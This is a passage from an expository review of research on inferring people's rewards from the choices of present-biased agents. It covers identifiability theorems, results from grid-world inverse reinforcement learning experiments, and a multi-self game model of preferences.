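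Both theorems also apply to time-consistent agents. An observer who watches an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 and then plans with γ = 0.95 has the same problem. The problem is harder with a hyperbolic discounter because no exponential planner matches it at every delay. A program designed to correct a person's bias must use a different discount function from theirs, which is the case the theorems cover.

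The altered gym rewards are also strange, since few people would enjoy paying for a membership and suffer terribly on leaving the building. An observer who knows something about people could rule them out. The restaurant program similarly limits the possible rewards by placing them only at restaurants. The theorems show that this knowledge must come from something other than the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate mention that watching an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, but the work they cite on this assumes exponential discounting.

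### When the discount function is unknown too

Economists usually have to estimate the discount function along with the utilities. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) considers a sophisticated agent with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It proves that for any values of β and γ, some set of utilities reproduces the agent's choices exactly. Without further assumptions, the choices therefore give no information about β or γ.

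One remedy is to find something that affects the future without affecting present enjoyment. For example, a price rise expected next month gives someone more reason to stock up now but doesn't change how much they enjoy the product today. The size of the response shows how heavily the person weighs the future. With two such conditions, Abbring and colleagues show that only finitely many pairs of β and γ fit the data. In practice, they can estimate the product βγ precisely but not β and γ separately, because the two affect these choices in nearly the same way. They suggest looking for preference reversals or a willingness to give up options, which are more specific signs of present bias.

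Delay alone is weak evidence of present bias, because a person with consistent preferences may also wait, hoping for an easier day. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) studies someone who must finish a task by a deadline, when the cost of doing it varies randomly from day to day. Suppose an observer knows the exact probability that the person finishes on each day, given that they have not finished before, and that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches. Then for any β and γ, some distribution of costs and benefits fits these probabilities exactly, whether the person is naive or sophisticated.

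In one of their examples, the person has no present bias, but observers who assume the wrong shape for the distribution of costs estimate β at between 0.56 and 0.82, even if they know the distribution's mean and variance. Asking the person each day how much they would pay to keep the option of waiting helps, because the value of waiting for an easier day falls quickly near the deadline for someone without present bias and more slowly for someone with it. But in this example, observers can learn little about β from five days of answers, and 20 days are enough only if they already know γ.

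### Assuming the wrong planner

In the late 2010s, researchers hoped that a program could learn how people plan instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with an obstacle that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018. If the planner can be anything at all, it might produce the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are, so we cannot infer the rewards from that behaviour. An agent that maximises a reward also acts exactly like one that minimises its negative.

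Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions. One of their programs first trained a neural network on tasks with known rewards, so that the network could learn how the demonstrator planned. Another was given no rewards and started from the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They tested these programs in grid worlds on simulated demonstrators, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The table shows what share of the maximum reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred rewards.

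| Demonstrator | Assumes near-optimal planning, exact calculation | Assumes noisy planning, neural network | Learns the planner, some rewards known | Learns the planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 96% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Sophisticated | 97% | 77% | 92% | 88% |
| Naive, with random errors | 48% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Sophisticated, with random errors | 48% | 75% | 99% | 77% |

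Without random errors, the exact program did best even though its assumption was wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that a wrong assumption does little harm if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because a planner then needs only that square's location. With random errors, learning the planner helped greatly, but only when the program had trained on tasks with known rewards. Whether the demonstrator was naive or sophisticated made almost no difference. The test was easy in this respect because, unlike the restaurant grid, most of these worlds may not have placed a temptation on the demonstrator's route.

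Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases and measured how much probability an observer gave to their true rewards. Observers who treated a biased person as rational but noisy sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the person's behaviour. For example, a short-sighted walker may take a small reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. Such an observer wrongly concludes that the walker values the small reward nearly as much as the larger one.

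An observer with the right model could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In a driving simulation, a driver who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four possible reward functions, so an observer learned almost nothing. A driver who looked three steps ahead behaved differently under some of them, which removed about half of the observer's uncertainty. The same is true in the restaurant walk. A consistent walker who reaches the café shows only that its value is above some minimum, while a naive walker who gives in on the way also shows that it is below some maximum.

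Chan and colleagues also reported that knowing the type of bias was often enough to infer rewards, even if the observer was wrong about its strength. But in later theoretical work, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of models, an error of any size in the assumed discount rate can have this effect.

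These results are compatible because the theorems describe the worst case over all reward functions. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, the observer had to choose among only 64 reward functions, which limited the kind of change that makes the two gyms look alike. The right type with a rough estimate of its strength may therefore be good enough when the observer already knows a lot about the possible goals.

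Most of these methods also assume that the person's way of acting stays the same, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. A naive person who learns from broken plans violates this assumption. Someone who gives in to donuts in the first week and takes the long route in the second may seem to have stopped liking donuts, when they have only learned to predict that they would give in again.

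### One player for each state

Another proposal models a person as having a separate reward function in each state, rather than a single one behind all their choices. The self in each state is a different player in a game, and r(s, t) is the value that the self in state s gives to state t. A system that helps the person looks for an equilibrium of this game.

At the gym, the self at the entrance values exercising at −8 and its benefits at 10, while the self inside values them at −16 and 15. The system can record both pairs of numbers without the discount function or a judgment about which self is biased. If all the selves share one reward function, the equilibrium condition becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, and its solution is the best plan.

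The system would learn these values from the person's reports. In the simplest version, whenever the person enters a state, the system learns how the current self values every state visited earlier. In a harder version, it can ask about only one earlier state per visit. The aim is to prove that the system's choices approach an equilibrium and to bound how much any self could still gain by departing from them, but the proposal does not include a proof.

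Asking each self what it wants would require a lot of information. With 100 states, an ordinary reward function has 100 values, while one that gives each state's self its own rewards has 10,000. At one question per visit, the system would need at least 10,000 visits to ask about them all. It also couldn't learn what a self wants unless the person entered that self's state, which is a serious drawback if the state is addiction. The answers would also have to be accurate, but someone who has just given in to temptation may say it was what they wanted all along.

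Even with perfect answers, a system that followed an equilibrium would be limited in how much it could help. At the gym, it would keep the person from buying a membership but would not help the self at the entrance get any exercise. In problems with several equilibria, such as the endless chain of rising offers, the system would also need a rule for choosing among them.
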